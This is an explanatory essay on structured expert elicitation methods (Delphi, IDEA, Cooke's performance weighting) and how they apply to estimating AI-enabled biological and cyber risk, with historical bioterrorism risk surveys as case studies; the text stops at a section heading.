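# Structured expert elicitation of AI-enabled biological and cyber risk

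## Why risk estimates are drawn from experts, and how a panel works

Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed, documented procedure to obtain numerical estimates from experts and combine them. Engineers, scientists and governments use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of an accident at a new reactor or the rise in sea level by 2100. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, especially to the risks that AI systems help people cause an epidemic or carry out cyberattacks with very large losses. Panel members estimate how likely these events are and how much more likely AI makes them, and they state how unsure they are of both estimates.

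### Events too rare to count

Insurers price fire insurance by counting past house fires. This approach fails for a deliberate epidemic, or for a cyberattack on the scale of a national disaster, because there have been few or none, and many different probabilities are consistent with a count of zero. If an event had a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of seeing none in fifty years would be about 95%. At 1 in 100 a year it would be about 61%, and at 1 in 20 about 8%. Fifty years without an event therefore puts an upper limit on its probability but doesn't show how far below that limit the probability is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say the historical record of biological weapons can provide an upper bound, and note that in other fields there is little data linking actual harm to AI systems.

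A longer record would not settle the matter either, since most of it comes from before attackers had capable AI to help them. Experiments cannot fill the gap because, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi*, researchers cannot run controlled trials on real adversaries.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar difficulty fifty years ago. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into an overall estimate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, doubt that the technique would work for AI without large changes, because it assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail. Breaking the problem up still helps, but each piece needs a probability, and where data are missing, an expert usually has to supply it. A later assessment of five American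 nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

### What a test score leaves out

AI developers run their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. These scores are quite informative about ability, but risk depends on more than ability. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly harm from four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a success does.

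In a hypothetical example, 200 criminal groups each attack five regional hospitals a year, 7% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $3 million. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, summed over the ways harm can occur. Here it is 1,000 × 0.07 × $3 million, or $210 million a year. If a new AI model raises the success rate to 12%, expected harm rises to $360 million. If the model also leads another 200 groups to attack at the same rate, it rises to $720 million. A benchmark score might help someone guess at the increase in the success rate, but it doesn't determine the new rate, because solving a test problem is different from disabling a working hospital. The score has almost no bearing on how many groups will try or what a hospital loses when they succeed.

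### Structured and unstructured opinion

Experts give their opinions on AI risk in many forms, but most are of little use for filling in a calculation like this one. An open letter gathers signatures under a text that a few people drafted, and readers cannot tell a signer who puts the danger at 1% from one who puts it at 50%. An unstructured interview gets closer to an expert's reasons, but the interviewer chooses the questions along the way, and a different interviewer might get a different answer from the same expert. A single-round opinion survey improves on both because respondents work alone and give numerical answers to the same questions. However, they never find out whether they read a question differently from one another, or whether another respondent knows something they do not.

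Hemming, Burgman and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that researchers should treat expert judgment like any other data, by asking questions of fact, using a repeatable method, and documenting enough for outsiders to criticise. They hope to reduce familiar errors, such as staying too close to the first number seen, following the group, and giving ranges that are too narrow. They also report that informal methods still prevail in their own field, conservation, where few published exercises contain enough detail for a reviewer to check.

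### The Delphi method

Most structured panels descend from the Delphi method, in which experts give repeated anonymous estimates and receive feedback on the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to RAND's manual for the method, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). In an early application, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and roughly 360. RAND kept the study secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer's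 account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), was the first journal article on the method, according to Khodyakov (2023).

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gave a reason for each part of the procedure. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, who tend to talk the most but do not necessarily know the most. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers pass on only a summary, removes the irrelevant discussion that occurs in meetings. Because the group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, nobody has to adopt the others' view for the panel to finish.

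For the hospital example, the organisers of such a panel write the question: "In 2028, criminal groups of moderate skill, with access to an AI model that has passed a certain test, make 100 attempts to disable the computer systems of a regional hospital. How many succeed?" They send it to six panellists with a briefing that defines the terms and collects the available evidence. Each panellist replies privately with a number and a written reason. The numbers are 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 70.

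A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary. The median is 11 and the middle half of the answers runs from 8 to 15. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of the method in which panellists outside that middle range have to defend their answer or reconsider it. Here, two people fall outside it. The one who answered 5 explains that many hospitals can restore their systems from backups within hours. The one who answered 70 had counted every intrusion as a success, including those that staff would clear up within a morning. In a classical Delphi the panel learns this through the written summaries, while many later versions add a moderated discussion. In both cases, the organisers then tighten the question so that only an outage of more than 48 hours counts as a success.

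The panellists answer again, still in private: 7, 8, 12, 12, 15 and 18. Three have changed their estimates. The mean, which was 20 in the first round because of a single misreading, is now 12, and so is the median. The organisers report the 12 together with the spread from 7 to 18, which is an equally important part of the result. They also ask the same question without any AI model in it. If the panel's answer is 7, that is the baseline risk, the estimated risk without the AI capability in question. The uplift, the increase due to AI access, is then 5 successes in every 100 attempts.

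Dalkey tested the procedure in 1968 on university students, using almanac questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses, which he thought was a fair imitation of what experts do. In one experiment, two groups of five alternated between anonymous questionnaires and face-to-face discussion over 20 questions. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and discussion 7 times, a difference too small to be statistically significant on its own, though other experiments leaned the same way. Dalkey also found that a group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its first answers, so disagreement was a usable warning sign. However, the errors were larger than random scatter around the truth would produce, because the students shared some mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

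It is unclear whether any of this holds for AI-enabled catastrophes. Dalkey distinguished knowledge from opinion, which has some evidence behind it, and from speculation, which has almost none. He was not sure that refined speculation would help a decision-maker. Another RAND report, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), was harsher and concluded that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

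### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues, like several other groups that estimate AI risk, use a modified Delphi method called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It grew out of Australian government requests for better biosecurity decisions. Its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, started in 2011.

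Under the protocol, each panellist makes two estimates alone, with a discussion in between. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower than people think. The discussion is meant to clarify the wording, bring out evidence and let panellists question each other's reasoning, not to reach consensus. Hemming and colleagues also suggest holding back the background material until the first estimates are in, because people drift towards figures they have just read.

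The discussion stage is slightly at odds with the RAND results. In one of Dalkey's experiments, students estimated alone, saw the group's answers, estimated again, talked in groups of two or three, and then estimated a third time, which is close to what IDEA prescribes. The anonymous feedback improved the group's answer on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8, so it made almost no difference. Hemming and colleagues rely on newer tests in which one discussion stage did make a Delphi panel more accurate. Both findings could be right, because Dalkey's students had no outside evidence to share and everyone understands a question about telephones in Africa in the same way, whereas questions about AI and crime are full of terms that people read differently.

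A real panel shows how much it can matter that experts interpret a question the same way. They were estimating the density of a starfish species on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14, so the mean went from more than seventy times the true value to more than twice it. In a larger trial, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled answers were more accurate than individual ones almost every time.

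IDEA also changes the form of an answer. Instead of one number, a panellist gives four, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. a confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two.

Panellists give their lowest and highest estimates first so that they consider how things might turn out badly or well before they settle on a best estimate. If a panellist states 70% confidence on ten similar questions, the true value should fall within their range on seven of them.

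Panellists choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales every range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. With best guess *B*, lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *C* and common level *S*, the new limits are *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*. For example, if a panellist answers the hospital question with a lowest value of 6, a highest of 24, a best guess of 12 and a confidence of 60%, the range at a common level of 80% becomes 4 to 28. Panellists are asked to name their own confidence level because researchers have found that this makes people less overconfident. For the probability of a single event, the protocol doesn't ask for a confidence level, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability. The analyst then combines the answers, most often with a plain average, though some methods give more weight to experts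 who do well on test questions.

### Experts and superforecasters

Hemming and colleagues report that age, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of how well an expert will estimate. Past performance on similar questions is the best predictor, but organisers rarely have data on it. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend a varied panel of 10 to 20 people, though accuracy improves little beyond a dozen.

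Superforecasters are instead chosen for their performance. They are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where entrants estimate the probability that events will happen by a set date and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The name comes from the team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in the IARPA tournament. A superforecaster may know little about virology or network security and has to learn what the question requires, but has a proven record of turning evidence into probabilities, which a virologist usually lacks. That record covers only questions that tournaments can score, which excludes catastrophes that have never happened. Some studies of AI risk ask both superforecasters and subject experts and compare their answers.

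### Conditional forecasts and two kinds of threshold

The hospital question was about what would happen if attackers had a particular AI model. A conditional forecast has the same form. It is the probability of an event, assuming something else has happened. An example is "If an AI system passes this test by the end of 2027, how likely is a major attack in 2028?" A panel can answer before anyone knows whether a system will pass, and so before any harm occurs, which is why conditional forecasts appeal to people who have to decide on safeguards in advance.

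Conditional forecasts are hard to check. If a forecast assumes that an AI system passes a certain test and no system does, nobody can score it. Lorenz and Fritz add that some conditional quantities have no final answer at all. The success rate of a certain kind of attacker against a certain kind of target depends on assumptions, and one failed attack is about as likely at a rate of 7 in 100 as at 12 in 100. The gap between two conditional forecasts also need not be the effect of AI alone. A world in which AI systems pass the test early may differ in other ways, such as in the tools defenders have, so careful organisers tell panellists what to hold fixed.

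Conditional estimates connect the two kinds of limit that a company or regulator can set. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, regardless of which capability causes it. For example, American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, which are attractive because developers can test for an ability but not for a risk. But anyone who sets a capability threshold at one level rather than a lower one has still made a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody has written it down.

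The panel's figures make the judgment explicit. At 1,000 attempts a year and $3 million in harm per success, an uplift of 5 successes per 100 attempts adds $150 million to the expected yearly harm. A regulator willing to accept an extra $100 million would have to set the capability threshold below the model in the question, while one willing to accept $200 million could let the model pass if the number of attackers stayed the same. No law yet prescribes such a calculation. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend assessing the gravest risks but largely leave the method undefined. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no agreement on what those are.

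## Weighting experts by tested accuracy: Cooke's method

Panel organisers usually lack a record of their experts' accuracy. The classical model, also called Cooke's method, creates one by testing the experts during the elicitation. Experts who do well on the test get more weight in the panel's final answer, and some get none. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the method in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

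### Seed questions and percentiles

The analyst asks the experts two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer, where there is too little data to answer them directly. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows their answers, or will soon, and the experts do not. For the hospital panel described earlier, a seed question might be: "Of the cyberattacks on regional hospitals that the national security agency recorded last year, what percentage shut down the hospital's systems for more than 48 hours?" The agency would have the figure but would not yet have published it. Studies commonly use ten seed questions.

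Experts answer each question in both sets with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They see a 5% chance that the truth lies below the 5th percentile, equal chances that it lies above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance that it lies above the 95th. The outer two numbers form a 90% range. Everyone uses the same percentiles, so the analyst doesn't have to rescale the answers as in the IDEA protocol. A one-off event has no percentiles, so a question like "Will there be a major attack in 2028?" does not fit the format. The analyst would have to ask about a quantity instead, such as the number of successes in 100 attempts.

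### The calibration score

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, the truth falls into these intervals with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that makes exactly this prediction. With *N* seed questions, let *s*ₖ be the share of true values that actually fell into interval *k*. The test statistic is

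*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. *T* is zero if the shares match the prediction exactly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a standard table, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

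Suppose Anna, Ben, Chloe and Dev answer ten seed questions, all of them about percentages. To keep the arithmetic short, each gives the same three numbers every time, and the true values are 25, 28, 35, 45, 48, 52, 55, 65, 72 and 75. Anna's percentiles are 30, 50 and 70. Four true values fall outside her 90% ranges, two on each side, and three fall in each inner interval. An accurate expert should expect about one outside. Her statistic is

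*T* = 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2

and her calibration score is about 0.10. Ben gives wider ranges, from 20 to 80, and five true values fall in each inner interval. His statistic is about 2.1 and his score 0.55. Chloe's ranges run from 40 to 60, and six true values fall outside them. She scores 0.002, about 300 times less than Ben.

Wide ranges do not guarantee a good score. If all ten true values fell inside an expert's ranges but below the medians, the score would be 0.001, because the medians would be consistently too high. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, which requires one true value below the expert's ranges, one above them, and eight within them, split evenly between those above and below the median.

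### The information score, the cutoff and the weights

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are, since a well-calibrated expert could still give ranges so wide that they rule out almost nothing. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this range that an expert's interval *k* takes up, the information for that question is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ). The expert's score is the average over all seed questions. It is zero for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range, and rises as the percentiles move closer together.

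An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, provided the calibration score reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff the weight is zero. In the example, Dev's very wide percentiles (10, 50 and 90) set the range for everyone, from 2 to 98 after the extension. Without a cutoff, the results are:

| Expert | Percentiles | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
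|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 30% |
| Ben | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 63% |
| Chloe | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.11 | 1% |
| Dev | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 6% |

Chloe's answers are by far the most informative, but she gets almost no weight. Experts' calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while their information scores differ by much less, so calibration largely determines the weights. Information matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated, as Ben and Dev are.

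The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights and scores the result on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives this combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information. A cutoff of 0.2 would remove Anna and Chloe and leave Ben with 92% of the weight. Cooke includes a cutoff so that experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe. Some practitioners set it so low that everyone keeps some weight. In a common variant, the analyst computes the information score separately for each question, so experts get less weight on questions where they give a wide range.

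### The record in other fields

Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, collected 45 expert panels that had used the method under contract. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports their comparison, in which performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels and also beat the panel's best single expert in 27. However, the paper notes that the scores were the product of calibration and information, the same formula used to set the weights.

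This was also an in-sample test, in which the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them, which tends to make the weights look better than they are. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and tests them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 newer studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of a study's seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a result like that would happen about one time in a thousand.

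The performance-weighted combination typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weighted one in-sample, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out questions. Its held-out calibration score was about 75% of the equal-weighted combination's, but it scored higher overall because it was about twice as informative. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. The average held-out calibration scores were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, both reasonably close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average. They estimated that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% range.

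So performance weights mainly give narrower ranges, with slightly worse calibration. That is worthwhile for many engineering decisions, but less clearly so for a regulator who worries most about the upper end of the range.

The same paper also tested point forecasts. The researchers used the average of the experts' medians to represent the common practice of asking experts for their best guesses and averaging them. The error of this average was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted distribution's median. Dividing the two figures gives 1.13, so performance weighting improved on equal weighting by only about 13%. Most of the gain over averaging best guesses came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions. In an American study of food-borne illness, one question asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples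 of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533. The true number was 200, and the medians of both combined distributions were close to it.

There is strong evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each simulated expert's answers came from several people. If experts differed only by luck, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about one panel in five.

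### Disputes over the tests

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, started the argument about in-sample tests with *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008), which examined how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng ran the same kind of test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then on 40 studies and found none.

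Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one question at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80%, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. This happens with every toss removed, and the errors add up. In 13 studies with enough seed questions, Cooke instead split the questions in half, and performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. The bias is real, but the coin example is extreme, and Cooke offered the bias only as a partial explanation of Clemen's result.

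Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly on each question, since it scores all their answers together. Cooke replied that scoring each forecast separately can reward the wrong forecaster. He imagined two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster predicts. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second is badly calibrated but gets the better score under a standard rule that scores each forecast separately. Many people would prefer the second forecaster, who is on the right side of 50% every day, so the example is less damaging to that rule than Cooke intended. Which forecaster is better depends on whether the user wants a correct probability or a correct guess.

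A more practical worry is that a panel's answer could depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst happened to find. Cooke and colleagues took a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and recalculated its weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Seven of the experts had all the weight under some sets and none under others.

The calibration score also assumes that each seed question is an independent test, but analysts often use the same indicator for several regions or years. If something unexpected moves all of these values at once, a good expert can miss many questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, one on political violence and another on terrorism and conflict,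 18 to 21 seed questions held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes a correction but finds that how individual experts are judged still depends on how the analyst models the dependence between questions.

The gain from performance weights may not be worth the effort. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Cooke and colleagues concede that seed questions take time to write and that finding an analyst who can run and explain the method is even harder. The case for performance weights is strongest when a few experts on a panel are much better calibrated than the rest. Performance weights had little advantage in Cooke's own data when a panel's best expert was poorly calibrated.

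### Applying the method to AI risk

The classical model has been applied to related risks, though none of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed was about AI. In one of them, 12 experts estimated for Health Protection England how people would respond to doses of agents that a terrorist might use. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted combination scored about twice as high as the equal-weighted one. In another, seven experts answered questions about terrorism, and the performance-weighted combination scored 1.3 times as high. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) also lists a 2012 study of information-security risks.

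Methods built for AI risk can combine experts' estimates differently. Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's estimate, then run a simulation that samples from all the experts' distributions. Their six-step outline has no step that weights experts by test results, though some cyber experts have done calibration exercises before estimating. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to one kind of AI risk model, which is a reason to test their accuracy.

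To do that, an analyst would need seed questions about a field with little history. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for unpublished measurements. AI developers and government testing institutes often hold such results before release, and could supply them as seed questions on the day of the elicitation. Panellists who work for the developer would have to skip those questions.

Controlled trials would probably provide the most relevant seed questions. In these trials, some people attempt laboratory or hacking tasks with an AI model and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results measures the uplift. One trial could supply several questions, such as what share of each group finished each task and how long they took. However, trials are expensive, and the answers from any one trial are likely to be correlated. If the participants were more skilled than the experts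 assumed, every completion rate would be higher than expected. Forecasters have already predicted the results of one laboratory trial, and the organisers scored their predictions.

Future benchmark scores are much easier to get. An analyst could ask experts what the best available model will score on ten cybersecurity tests in six months, then wait for the results. But these scores all depend on the general pace of AI progress. Suppose a developer releases a much stronger model than the panel expected. Three of the ten scores might land above an expert's 95th percentile, six between the median and the 95th, and one just below the median. That expert's calibration score would be about 0.01, even though their only mistake was underestimating AI progress. Most of the weight would go to whoever expected the fastest progress, and that person may know nothing about how criminals choose their targets.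 Adding more benchmarks would not help much. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones.

Questions about real incidents are the closest to actual harm. A cyber panel could estimate how many hospitals will report a ransomware attack next quarter, or the median cost of recovery. But these figures partly reflect changes in who has to report, and for most incidents nobody knows whether the attackers used AI. In biology there are hardly any incidents to count. If every expert is almost certain that there will be no deliberate epidemics next year, and there are none, the analyst can't tell which of them is better calibrated.

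A good score on any of these would be useful only if it predicted accuracy on the target questions. Evidence from other fields shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely check answers to the target questions, because the true values seldom become known. Seed and target questions are probably more alike for ice sheets, where the seed questions are also about measurements of ice, than for epidemics, where the seed question might be about a benchmark score and the target question about the probability of an epidemic.

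One way to narrow it would be to weight experts separately for each part of a risk model. Trial results could test the experts who estimate how often attacks succeed, and recovery costs could test those who estimate damage. But it is hard to think of a seed question to test estimates of how many people would try to cause an epidemic if AI made it easier.

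## Expert estimates of biological attack before large language models

Experts were estimating the probability of a biological attack long before anyone asked how AI might change it. Some of their estimates can now be compared with events. One dispute over their methods, in an assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, was about a problem that also affects estimates of AI risk.

### The Lugar survey

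In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 experts on national security and weapons proliferation. They included people on the political right and left and several dozen abroad, but no serving members of the administration. Eighty-five replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) lists all their names but does not show who gave which answer.

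Two of the 21 questions asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", one in the next five years and one in the next ten. The five-year median was 10% and the average 19.7%. The ten-year median was 20% and the average 32.6%. The ten-year answers varied widely. Of the 79 people who answered, three put the probability below 4% and 32 put it at 40% or more, including four who put it at 97% or more.

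Some of the disagreement probably came from the wording. The question didn't define "major" or "numerous", so one respondent may have had twenty deaths in mind and another twenty thousand. The respondents answered only once, gave no ranges and never saw one another's reasons, so nobody would have noticed such a difference. Lugar warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll. He wanted to find out where well-informed people agreed and disagreed.

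Lugar's report contained only charts of the answers, so Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reconstructed the individual replies to eight questions about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the respondents, which the survey gave no way to examine. About 12% of the answers lay between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Booker and colleagues suspect that many people answered exactly 50%, which can be a way of saying "I don't know".

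Lugar also said the combined risk of an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. If the four risks were independent, combining the medians would give similar figures of 48% and 67%, but Lugar said they were not independent.

Writers repeated the figures much more often than the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey by mid-2023, and only 14 of them criticised its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted its numbers, 14 mentioned how much the answers varied. Lugar's staff had put the percentages up front because they expected the press to report them. Michael Huemer, one of the few critics, argued that the people most worried about threats to national security are the most likely to become national security experts.

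### The Homeland Security assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats regularly, as a guide to spending on biodefence. The department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), who had all served on the committee that reviewed the assessment, write in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that dozens of biological weapons experts supplied its probabilities.

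*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a National Academies committee report, describes how the department's assessment used an event tree, a method borrowed from nuclear safety. The tree had 17 stages, starting with how often a group would try to attack and continuing through its choice of target and weapon to the points where the authorities might stop the attack. Each possible outcome at each stage had a probability. The computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the number of deaths expected at the end. The risk from a biological agent was the sum of these results for all the paths that used it.

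For each branch, the experts gave a range of possible probabilities and how likely each was. A computer drew from these distributions 500 times for each of 28 agents. The main result was a ranking of the agents, with an average and a 5th-to-95th percentile range for each.

The department then divided all the results by the same undisclosed number so that the 28 averages added up to 1. Readers could see that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether the difference was two deaths or twenty thousand. The committee guessed that officials had wanted to make the figures less stark. The department had also classified the report as secret and released only portions of it, so it is harder to see how much its experts disagreed than how much Lugar's did.

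### Adversaries who adapt

The department asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to review the method. The Council's 2008 report recommended against using the assessment until the department had corrected it. The main objection was that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if those decisions were natural events. Reinforcing a city's buildings does not change the chance of an earthquake, but terrorists can see which defences a government has built and plan around them. The Council wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

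Suppose experts think a group has a 70% chance of choosing weapon A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 30% chance of choosing weapon B, which would kill 800. The expected number of deaths from an attack is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 800, or 940. The government then buys a treatment that cuts the deaths from weapon A to 100. If the experts' probabilities stay the same, expected deaths fall to 310, and the treatment appears to remove two-thirds of the risk. But a group that knows about the treatment would choose weapon B, so expected deaths would be 800, only about 15% lower than before.

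The Council proposed three kinds of model in which the analyst specifies the attackers' aims and resources and calculates what they would do. The simplest is a decision tree in which the attackers pick the best option at each of their decision points. In another, the government invests in defences, the attackers respond to what they see, and the government then reacts to the attack. The third uses game theory.

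Parnell and colleagues also made a weaker argument. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they wrote, experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing planes. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But any particular attack is improbable in advance because so many are possible, and an event tree adds up the risk from all of them. If the total is too low, the error is in the experts' probabilities rather than the multiplication.

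In the *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), Department of Homeland Security officials replied that their intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and how they make decisions before giving any probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent adversary. They reported that one member of the National Research Council's committee had accepted this as possible at a 2007 meeting. They had also polled leading risk analysts, found them divided, and concluded that the Council had presented one side of an open debate as settled.

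Their best point was that some of the Council's alternatives assumed terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, which the government's own models could not always predict. Terrorists' choices depend on the harm they expect to cause, and nobody had the data to estimate that.

The department's argument works for forecasting. An analyst asked how likely an attack is next year with current defences can think through the terrorists' options and give an estimate. The argument works much less well for deciding which defences to buy, which was the purpose of the assessment, because the analysts' estimates apply only to the defences they had in mind. The Council said experts could be asked about terrorists' decisions only if their answers were conditional on the threats, resources and technology of the time, which it called a daunting task. In the example above, the organisers would have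 to ask about the choice of weapon twice, once with the treatment and once without it. With ten possible defences that could be combined freely, they would need 1,024 versions of the question.

Several of the Council's other criticisms were specific to this assessment. It said that the disease models needed data that did not exist and that the calculation of repeated attacks was wrong. The department denied most of the alleged mathematical errors. The Council also saw no point in collecting a distribution for each probability, since using only the averages would leave the analysis unchanged. The averages are enough to calculate the expected number of deaths, but the distributions are needed to show how unsure the experts were.

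The objection about adaptation applies to any elicitation about deliberate attack, and AI makes it more pressing. If a panel estimates how much an AI model raises the success rate of each method of attack, and the analyst assumes that attackers will keep using their current methods, the estimate of added risk will probably be too low, because attackers can switch to whichever method the model helps with most. For the same reason, the estimated benefit of a safeguard on one method will probably be too high. The objection to hiding absolute figures also applies, because a ranking of dangers can help divide a budget but can't show whether a risk exceeds a limit.

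### The 2015 Delphi and the 2022 tournament

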